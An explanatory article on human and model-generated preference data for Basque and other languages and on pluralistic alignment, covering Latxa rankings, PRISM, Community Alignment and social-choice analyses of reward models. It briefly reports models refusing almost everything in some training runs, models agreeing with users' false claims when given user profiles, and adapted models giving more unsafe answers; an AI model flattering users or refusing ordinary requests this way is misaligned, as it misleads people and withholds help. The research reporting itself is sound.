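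Participants could win prizes in a raffle, and being more active improved their chances. The raffle brought in more people, but it also attracted dishonest users who submitted as many judgements as they could, regardless of quality. The organisers looked for these users with automatic rules and manual checks, and banned those they found. The organisers had also warned participants that wrong answers to control questions would exclude them from the raffle. Sainz and colleagues do not report how many people they banned or how many bad entries may remain.

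Paying for 12,890 preferences at the $1.30 per comparison used by Banerjee and colleagues would cost about $16,800. Volunteers saved the team that expense, but it still needed 11 A100 processors to run the open models. If these ran day and night for two weeks, they used about 3,700 processor-hours, costing up to $11,000 at the price assumed earlier for the faster H100. Prizes, staff time and access to commercial models would add to that.

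### What made a chatbot better at Basque

Eighteen of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They started from the base model, the base model after further pretraining on Basque, or the Instruct model. The team could then add any combination of three kinds of data: 4.3 million Basque documents, a million English instructions with answers, and Basque translations of those instructions. Three starting points and eight possible data combinations, including no added data, gave 24 options. The team dropped the redundant ones, which left 18, including the unchanged Instruct model.

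Sainz and colleagues wanted to avoid transferring a stronger model's abilities to theirs, so they used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to write the English instructions and answers, and the Basque-trained base model to translate them. The other three models in the comparison were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a 70-billion-parameter Latxa.

The team fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the preferences and rescaled the scores to average 1,000. Most of the 90% confidence intervals extend 10 to 17 points from the score.

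| Model | Content | Language | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,183 | 1,093 | 1,188 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1,150 | 1,082 | 1,153 |
| Latxa 70B | 1,127 | 1,083 | 1,141 |
| 8B Instruct + Basque text + instructions in both languages | 1,047 | 1,038 | 1,050 |
| 8B base + Basque text and both sets of instructions together | 1,026 | 1,019 | 1,025 |
| 8B base + Basque text first, then both sets of instructions | 1,008 | 1,008 | 1,008 |
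| 8B Instruct + Basque text only | 935 | 974 | 942 |
| 8B Instruct + both sets of instructions only | 943 | 944 | 936 |
| 8B Instruct, unchanged | 766 | 783 | 722 |

Basque text mattered most. Training on Basque text and English instructions, without Basque instructions, raised the 8B Instruct model's overall score from 722 to 1,038 and its average accuracy on 14 Basque tests from 51.8% to 64.2%.

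The separate questions helped distinguish the effects of text and instructions. The Instruct model trained only on Basque text and the one trained only on instructions scored about equally on content, but the one trained on text wrote better Basque. Adding instructions in both languages to the text raised the overall score by another 108 points, because training on text alone had made the model worse at following requests. Average accuracy on the 14 tests rose by only 1.5 points, so a team relying on those tests could easily have missed that decline.

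Developers usually teach a base model the new language first and instructions second. Starting from the Instruct model instead worked better, by 42 points in the ranking and about three points on the tests. Meta had already given that model SFT and preference training, mostly in English, and some of what it learned probably carried over to Basque, which would be another case of cross-lingual transfer. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from Meta's preference comparisons and how much from its SFT examples.

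The change lowered the best 8B model's average test accuracy from 77.0% to 74.7% in English and from 76.8% to 73.0% in Spanish, which nearly all Basque speakers in Spain also use.

Latxa 70B was trained on Basque text and English instructions, but no Basque instructions. It averaged 77.5% on nine Basque tests, up from 68.1% for the original Llama but below GPT-4o (81.5%) and Claude (85.5%). On questions about local culture, it beat GPT-4o by 77.7% to 74.8%. Training it took about 16,000 processor-hours, eight times as many as the equivalent 8B model.

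HiTZ, the university centre that developed Latxa, wrote in its 2025 annual report that the model had reached "GPT‑level performance in public human evaluations". That is true of the quality of its Basque, where the difference from GPT-4o is within the margin of error, but participants preferred GPT-4o on content and overall quality.

Across all the models, average scores on the Basque tests closely matched positions in the public ranking, with a rank correlation above 0.8. Automatic tests could therefore replace some human evaluation in a language with few volunteers. They are less reliable for choosing between good models, since Claude beat GPT-4o on every Basque test but placed below it in the public ranking.

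### How much safety carried over

None of the new training was designed to make the models refuse harmful requests. To find out whether the models had kept Llama's safety training, Sainz and colleagues wrote 50 prompts in Basque and English on subjects such as drugs, terrorism and self-harm. Some were unsafe and others only looked unsafe. Three people judged the answers.

| Model | Unsafe answers in Basque | Unsafe answers in English |
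|---|---|---|
| 8B Instruct, unchanged | 8% | 4% |
| 8B Instruct + Basque text + English instructions | 24% | 16% |
| 8B base + Basque text + English instructions | 44% | 20% |
| 70B Instruct, unchanged | 20% | 8% |
| Latxa 70B | 4% | 4% |

Starting from the Instruct model nearly halved the rate of unsafe answers in Basque compared with starting from the base model, so part of the safety training transferred. The unchanged 8B model looks safest of the three small models only because it often failed to understand the request and wrote something incoherent but harmless. Training in Basque made the model more useful, including to people with bad intentions.

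The model already understood English, so the rise from 4% to 16% in English needs another explanation. It may have lost some of its safety training. But the percentages imply only about 25 unsafe prompts, so the increase is just three answers. The model almost never refused harmless requests.

A larger test of social bias gives firmer evidence of transfer. It measures how often a model answers correctly when a stereotype suggests a wrong answer. In Basque, the 8B Instruct model scored 71.0% before adaptation and 70.8% after, while the model built from the base version scored 51.7%.

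### Language before preferences

Both answers in a translated pair are in machine-made Basque, so Llama-eus could learn little from them about grammar or word choice. But it already wrote reasonable Basque, so it could still learn from their content. A model that cannot write Basque would almost never produce either answer, so DPO has little to reinforce. Ordinary DPO also failed on Llama 3 8B in Swahili and Bengali.

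Human comparisons of a model's own answers could improve its grammar, because people can choose the more fluent answer, but this is a slow way to learn a language. If both answers are full of mistakes, a person's choice shows only which mistakes are less annoying. The model can learn correct forms more cheaply from ordinary text, of which Latxa's collection had about 3.5 billion tokens. A team with little money should therefore spend it on good text first and collect comparisons once the model writes well. Sainz and colleagues caution that Basque has just enough text for this approach, and that their findings may not apply to languages with much less.

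The researchers released the prompts, answers and preferences, and left preference training for later because it would have doubled the work. The collection is larger than Banerjee and colleagues' 10,000 human pairs for English conversation, but it includes ties, and many of the preferences compare answers from weak models. Because content and language were labelled separately, a team could train on either or both.

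No published study appears to have trained a model on these preferences, although developers of newer Basque models may have used them. In May 2026 the blogger xezpeleta named two of the newer models, Kimu and Latxa Qwen3 VL, in *zein hizkuntza eredu da hobea euskaraz*, and noted that general open models were also getting noticeably better at Basque. To keep the comparisons up to date, the organisers would have to ask the same small community to volunteer again.

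### Preference data in Indonesian, Arabic and Thai

Other projects also tend to use human comparisons for testing and model-made ones for training.

| Data | Comparisons | Who judged the answers | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-eus, Basque | 61,135 | GPT-4, in English | DPO |
| Latxa, Basque | 12,890 | Basque speakers | Ranking models |
| IndoPref, Indonesian | 4,099 | Indonesian speakers | Testing judges |
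| Jais 2, Arabic and English | Over 200,000 | Mainly a leading language model | DPO |
| JAI-1, Thai and English | 79,811 | GPT-4o and Claude for some; no human judges reported | DPO |

The *Jais 2* team began with public preference collections, which may contain some human choices. It used one model to rewrite the prompts, Jais itself to generate answers, and another model to criticise those answers and supply a preferred response. The paper reports no new human comparisons. DPO improved instruction following in both languages, but only after the model had been trained on more than 600 billion tokens of Arabic.

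In *JAI-1*, Rutherford, Karnjanaekarin and colleagues (2025) describe DPO on a Thai model with 75 billion parameters as a way to incorporate human preferences, though they report no human comparisons either. GPT-4o scored answers for 7,893 conversation pairs, and Claude checked another 4,456 for invented facts. The remaining 67,462 pairs came from cases where a model had failed to follow instructions. The paper also lists Thai fluency as a goal of this stage but doesn't say how many pairs were used for it. Versions of GPT-4o and Claude then judged two of the final tests, so some of JAI-1's lead over a rival Thai model may reflect preferences shared by the judges and the models used to prepare its training data.

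For *INDOPREF*, Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) collected 522 prompts from native Indonesian speakers, who wrote many from scratch and adapted others from teaching materials and articles. Five models answered each prompt. Two groups of native speakers rated every answer for relevance and fluency and picked the best one, and the team converted their judgements into preference pairs. Indonesian has more than 200 million speakers, yet the dataset has less than a third as many comparisons as the Basque collection. It is still about 24 times the size of the Indonesian part of HelpSteer3, for which Nvidia recruited paid annotators.

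Wiyono and colleagues used the pairs to test 12 models as judges. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, predicted the human preference 74.3% of the time, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4.1. When the judging instructions were in Indonesian instead of English, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell to 63.5%, while Gemini's hardly changed. On translation tasks, no model's accuracy exceeded 61%. The two groups of annotators had agreed closely, so inconsistent labels are unlikely to explain all of these errors. However, the study had few annotators, from a narrow range of backgrounds, and other Indonesians might have chosen differently.

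## Community Alignment: people in five countries who want different answers

People who speak the same language often want different answers to the same question. Preference training works poorly in this case because it merges everyone's choices into one reward, so the majority's answer displaces the minority's. Annotators can also choose only among the answers they see, which tend to be alike. Meta's Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, mainly addresses the lack of variety in the answers annotators see.

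### How 60% becomes 98%

Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer answer A to a prompt and 40% prefer answer B. The Bradley–Terry model fits this split with a single gap between the rewards:

r_A − r_B = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405

If the reference model gives the two answers equal probability and β is 0.1, the best policy has odds of e^(0.405/0.1), or about 58 to 1, in favour of A. Users then get A 98% of the time, including the 40% who prefer B. With β at 1, the policy would give A 60% of the time.

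Reproducing the split in preferences would satisfy fewer people than always giving the majority's answer. If 60% of users prefer A and 40% prefer B, a policy that gives A to a random 60% of users and B to the rest would satisfy 52% of them (0.6² + 0.4²), while one that always gives A would satisfy 60%. Doing better requires some information about who is asking.

A shared reward also ignores how much each choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine an assistant that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for their studies. Training on their choices makes the assistant mention the grants less often. Most users gain a little, while poorer students lose information they need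 to work out how to afford college. Suppose 80 students gain one point each and 20 lose ten points each. The group is 120 points worse off, but the comparisons show only that 80 students preferred one answer and 20 preferred the other.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

Family income is an example of hidden context, meaning information that affects people's choices but is missing from the training data. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry training with hidden context ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair of answers equally likely to come up, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

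Suppose 55% of annotators rank three answers A > B > C and 45% rank them B > C > A.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

A majority prefers A to each alternative, yet B gets the highest reward. Without C in the dataset, A would win. A's supporters could also make A win if they all falsely claimed to prefer C to B, because B's average would fall to 45% and C's would rise to only 50%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

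B may be a reasonable compromise, since everyone ranks it first or second. But developers who train a reward model in the usual way adopt this rule without deliberately choosing it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that the rule can fail large groups as well as small ones, by diluting a strong majority preference or averaging out a rare but important one.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how much average satisfaction can be lost in this way. In their model, each user assigns every answer a private value between 0 and 1. If a user values one answer d more than another, they pick it with probability σ(kd), where a larger k means that choices follow values more closely. A training method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value its policy achieves.

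Some of the loss is unavoidable because the comparisons do not contain the necessary information. Suppose one user in five values A at 1 and B at 0, while the other four value A at 0 and B at 0.1. With k at 5, A wins 50% of comparisons (0.2 × σ(5) + 0.8 × σ(−0.5)), so the data shows a tie. But A's average value is 0.20 and B's is only 0.08. When there are many possible answers and each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

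(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

For k = 5 this is about 2.5. RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in this analysis, can do much worse. If the policy must stay close to a reference model, their worst-case distortion grows exponentially with k, and for some ways of choosing the pairs it has no upper limit. These figures are for the least favourable populations the assumptions allow and do not estimate the loss in any real model.

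Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which corresponds to a voting rule called maximal lotteries, achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a policy whose answers win at least half of comparisons against those of any other permitted policy. Without a reference model to constrain it, NLHF would always give A in the three-answer example. It would do the same in the 60–40 example, so a better way of counting votes would still leave the minority without its preferred answer.

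Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of possible scores for each answer, so that a wide range signals disagreement. They tested this on Anthropic's data, in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and the method detected where the two goals conflicted. On prompts designed to get around safety training, marking down answers with a wide range of scores also made the reward model much less likely to score harmful answers highest.

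### PRISM: no majority favourite

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of Community Alignment, examines how much people disagree in practice. The researchers recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries. Participants described their backgrounds and values, then talked to some of 21 language models about anything they liked, about their values, or about something controversial. They rated up to four models' opening answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidelines on what made an answer good.

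Participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average. That comes to about £15,750 in total, or £0.58 for each of the 27,172 sets of answers they rated.

The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Mistral 7B placed seven positions higher among participants from Africa than overall, and PaLM 2 placed four lower among Americans. In a simulation where 100 white Americans chose one model for everyone, non-white participants tended to like that model less than one chosen by a representative group.

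In the representative US sample, the most popular model was a participant's first choice at most 45% of the time when it appeared with three others, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. People preferred another model more than half of the time, though they may still have found the most popular model's answer acceptable. Ratings also varied from person to person when participants asked about the same thing. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists.

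### Twenty-one models with similar values

PRISM's participants could judge only what the models wrote. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested whether the usual answers cover what people want, in a study first released in 2025. They measured people and models on two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey:

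- Traditional values emphasise religion, family ties, respect for authority and national pride. Secular-rational values give these less weight and favour reason and individual autonomy.
- Survival values put economic and physical security first and go with low trust and tolerance. Self-expression values favour environmental protection, equality for women and LGBTQ+ people, and a say in public decisions.

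The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of the five countries. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips or for help talking to a parent, and chose among four answers to each. Two answers represented opposite ends of a value dimension, one was balanced, and the fourth was the default answer from Llama 3.3 70B. Seventy percent of the prompts used one of the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions.

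The researchers gave each choice a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 along its dimension and averaged each person's scores. In every country most people were near the middle, but a substantial number fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values. The 21 models, answering the same prompts in English, fell almost entirely into the secular-rational and self-expression combination. Their answers matched the preferences of only 41% of people, where a match means scoring at least as high as the lowest model score on both dimensions.

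The 41% figure leaves out every choice of the default Llama answer, which people picked 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the default usually fell at the self-expression or secular-rational end, which gave that end two of the four options. Many people were evidently content with a standard answer, so 41% is a poor measure of how many users the models satisfy. With the default included, preferences shifted towards self-expression, but many people in every country still leaned towards survival values.

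On these everyday requests, the five countries' results also looked much alike. People within each country differed on both dimensions, so a different model for each country would leave most of this disagreement in place.

The language of the prompt had some effect on the models' responses. Some models moved towards traditional and survival values when prompted in Hindi. When asked to introduce a paper about Wikipedia, Llama 3.1 8B emphasised inclusivity and civic engagement in English, but free access, accuracy and saving time in Hindi.

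### Choosing from answers that are all alike

When a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss", some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, while others would prefer secular comfort. If all the candidate answers are secular, a religious annotator can choose only the best secular one. DPO will then make that answer more likely, and the record won't show that the annotator wanted something else. Hiring more religious annotators would not fix this, because they would be choosing from the same secular answers.

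Preference datasets usually get their candidate answers by sampling a model several times independently. On average across the models, only 15% of sets of four such answers included a traditional one, and 30% included a survival-oriented one. The 15% rate implies that about 4% of single answers are traditional, so a team would have to show annotators at least 23 answers instead of four to include a traditional one in 60% of sets. Raising the temperature did not reliably help, because differently worded answers can express the same values.

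Zhang and colleagues instead asked a model to write all four answers together so that they "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer from 30% to 53%. When a user was procrastinating and wanted to chat, GPT-4o's four independent answers all began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. The answers written together differed in substance, with one suggesting five minutes of work first and another saying that life is not all about productivity.

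### Does variety help a model learn?

The researchers trained Llama models on PRISM's opening prompts with three sets of candidate answers: independent answers from Llama 3.3 70B, negatively correlated answers from the same model, and PRISM's original answers from 21 models. A GPT-4o judge chose the answer in each set that best expressed a given value. The researchers then tried four ways of learning from these choices: putting ten examples in the model's prompt, SFT, SFT followed by DPO, and SFT followed by GRPO.

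The table shows how often the judge rated the adapted Llama 3.1 8B as expressing the target value better than the original did. If the adaptation had no effect, the figure would be about 50%.

| Method | Traditional, 21 models' answers | Traditional, negatively correlated | Survival, 21 models' answers | Survival, negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 51.1% | 52.5% | 49.4% | 42.8% |
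| SFT | 56.3% | 69.6% | 61.4% | 73.9% |
| DPO | 56.3% | 81.2% | 61.6% | 80.8% |
| GRPO | 58.3% | 82.7% | 65.0% | 79.6% |

With independent answers from a single model, DPO scored about 50% on both values. Asking one model for varied answers therefore worked better than sampling 21 models independently, and it was much simpler to run. But when the answers were used as examples in the prompt and the target was survival values, the small model scored worse with the varied answers than with PRISM's original ones.

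Reinforcement learning also worked poorly with the unvaried data, even though GRPO samples new answers. If all the answers to a prompt express the same values, they earn the same reward and their advantages are zero, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce. In some runs with low KL penalties, models trained on PRISM's short answers replied "no" to almost everything. The team had to set the penalty separately for each combination of model, value and dataset.

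GPT-4o both labelled the training data and scored the results. It matched the researchers' own labels in 85.8% of 120 test pairs on the traditional dimension and 78.3% on the survival dimension. Zhang and colleagues argue convincingly that these errors do not undermine the negative result, because a method that cannot learn even GPT-4o's preferences from unvaried answers has failed, whatever those preferences measure. The positive result is weaker because it shows that the models learned what GPT-4o labels as traditional, and a religious reader in Brazil or India might not agree with those labels. Surface cues may also have helped, since several adapted models began their answers with phrases such as "From a Scientific Perspective".

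### The dataset

For Community Alignment, a data-labelling company hired 3,603 annotators in two rounds in 2025. In the first turn of a conversation, annotators chose among three negatively correlated answers and one default answer, all from Llama 3.3 70B. In later turns, all four answers were negatively correlated. The researchers instructed the model not to say whose perspective an answer took.

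| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per annotator | 19 | 67 |
| Prompts judged by at least ten people | None | 2,582 |
| Pay per hour | £9 | $28–90, depending on country and education |

Annotators chose one of four answers in each comparison, which yields three pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer, or about 700,000 pairs in all. Zhang and colleagues do not report the total cost. If annotators worked at PRISM's pace of about 15.5 comparisons an hour, their pay came to between $420,000 and $1.35 million, or $1.80 to $5.80 per comparison. The true figure may be higher, because annotators also had to explain 44% of their choices in writing.

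Annotators followed their own opinions instead of a rubric, and the dataset keeps each person's choices separate. Nvidia's procedure for HelpSteer3, by contrast, removed judgements that differed too much from the rest. With ten or more people judging the same answers, researchers can measure how divided opinion is. Ten people are too few to establish which answer a population prefers on any one prompt. If 60% of the population prefers A to B, a random group of ten will favour B about 17% of the time and split evenly 20% of the time. Patterns across many prompts are more reliable.

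Recruiting a cross-section of each country was difficult. In India, 69% of annotators were men and about 82% had at least a degree. Many people over 55 struggled with the annotation software and needed help by video call. The researchers selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance it by education. All annotators had to read instructions and write explanations in English, which excluded people who speak only Hindi or Portuguese.

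The prompts written in advance avoided politics, health and human rights, where people may disagree most, although annotators could raise such subjects themselves. What counted as "diverse values" also depended on a single model's output. Five countries are a small part of the world, and cultural differences are only crudely represented by two dimensions. The training experiments used GPT-4o's labels, so they do not show whether a model trained on the annotators' own choices would please people in the five countries more.

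### Giving different people different answers

Pluralistic alignment refers to methods that serve people with conflicting values. In the 60–40 example, a model could describe both A and B in one answer, pick one at random in proportion to its support, or be steered to give each user the answer they prefer. Steering can satisfy everyone if each user's preference is known. If the system has to predict preferences, it must be right more than 60% of the time to satisfy more people than always giving A.

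Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, steer by country. They used PRISM to train separate reward models for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada, starting from a general reward model. Their method mostly keeps pairs on which local annotators disagreed with the general model, then gives each pair the weight:

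w = min( e^((r_c − r_r)/τ), 1 )

Here r_c and r_r are the general model's scores for the answers that the local annotator chose and rejected, and τ controls how quickly the weight falls. With τ at 1, a pair has a weight of 0.61 if the general model scores the rejected answer 0.5 higher than the chosen one, and 0.05 if it scores it 3 higher. The method therefore learns mainly from mild disagreements, on the theory that strong ones are more likely to be mistakes or to make the model too biased.

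One small reward model predicted local choices 58.6% of the time on average before local training, 62.1% after ordinary training on all of a country's pairs, and 63.4% with a tuned version of the new method. The largest gain over ordinary training was in Mexico, from 60.9% to 67.7% with an untuned version. On test pairs that the team classed as distinctive to a country, the tuned method reached only 28.7%, barely above the 27.4% from ordinary training. Oh and colleagues do not want this figure to be too high, because a high figure could mean the model is biased. But a community may care most about the strong disagreements, which the method plays down.

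Few groups can supply thousands of labels. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, start with 500 or fewer. They feed chosen and rejected answers to a language model, record its activations (the numbers it computes internally), and train a simple classifier to tell the two kinds apart. The classifier then labels up to 50,000 more pairs for DPO or a similar method. This worked better than training directly on the original 500 labels, which would cost $650 at $1.30 each. But the training experiments used standard preference datasets, so they are only weak evidence that the method works for groups with unusual preferences.

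Galatolo and Beloucif also found that a pretrained model's activations for PRISM's chosen and rejected answers formed distinct clusters. After SFT and preference training, the difference between them shrank or disappeared, whereas on standard preference datasets it grew. Existing assistants trained on mainstream preferences may therefore be poor at labelling answers for people with other preferences.

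Personalisation goes further by adapting a model to each user. Zhang and colleagues found so much disagreement within countries that a person's own past choices should predict what they prefer better than their nationality does. Researchers can test this with Community Alignment, which has a median of 26 conversations per annotator. The best current reward models struggle to choose correctly on *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which pairs answers of equal general quality that differ only in how well they suit a particular user.

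Users can also switch to another company's model. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) proves that, under certain market conditions, competition between providers that personalise their models can serve every user as well as a fully aligned model would, even if no provider shares any user's goals. Speakers of a language in which only one model works well would gain little from this competition.

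### Preferences a model should not follow

Some preferences conflict with other people's rights. In the training experiments, the judge's definition of survival values included an ethnocentric outlook and low tolerance, so a model trained to maximise those values could learn to disparage foreigners or gay people. Zhang and colleagues used the value dimensions to test what a dataset can teach, and they say they do not advocate deploying such models or satisfying every preference.

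People's preferences can also work against their own interests. Kirk and colleagues cite participants who want models to seem human despite evidence of harm, and ask whether to limit which feedback counts as legitimate. Personalisation adds the risk of flattery. In the study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, user profiles made models more likely to agree with false claims.

Training a model towards a value can make it less accurate, even when the value sounds harmless. Two Llama models trained towards secular-rational values with different methods were asked whether organic food is healthier than genetically modified food. One answered that this was a myth, and the other that the evidence was inconclusive. The training was meant to change the values the models expressed, but it also changed how confidently they described the science.

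Giving everyone the same answer, the usual alternative, also favours some people's values. A developer can let users decide on tone, examples and which considerations come first, while keeping factual claims and protections for other people fixed. This is hard to learn from ordinary comparisons, because annotators choose between whole answers and may accept a false statement in an answer whose tone they like. Labelling accuracy separately would help, much as the Basque volunteers judged content and language separately. Someone still has to decide what stays fixed, and people in the five countries would disagree about that too on questions such as blasphemy or gender roles.
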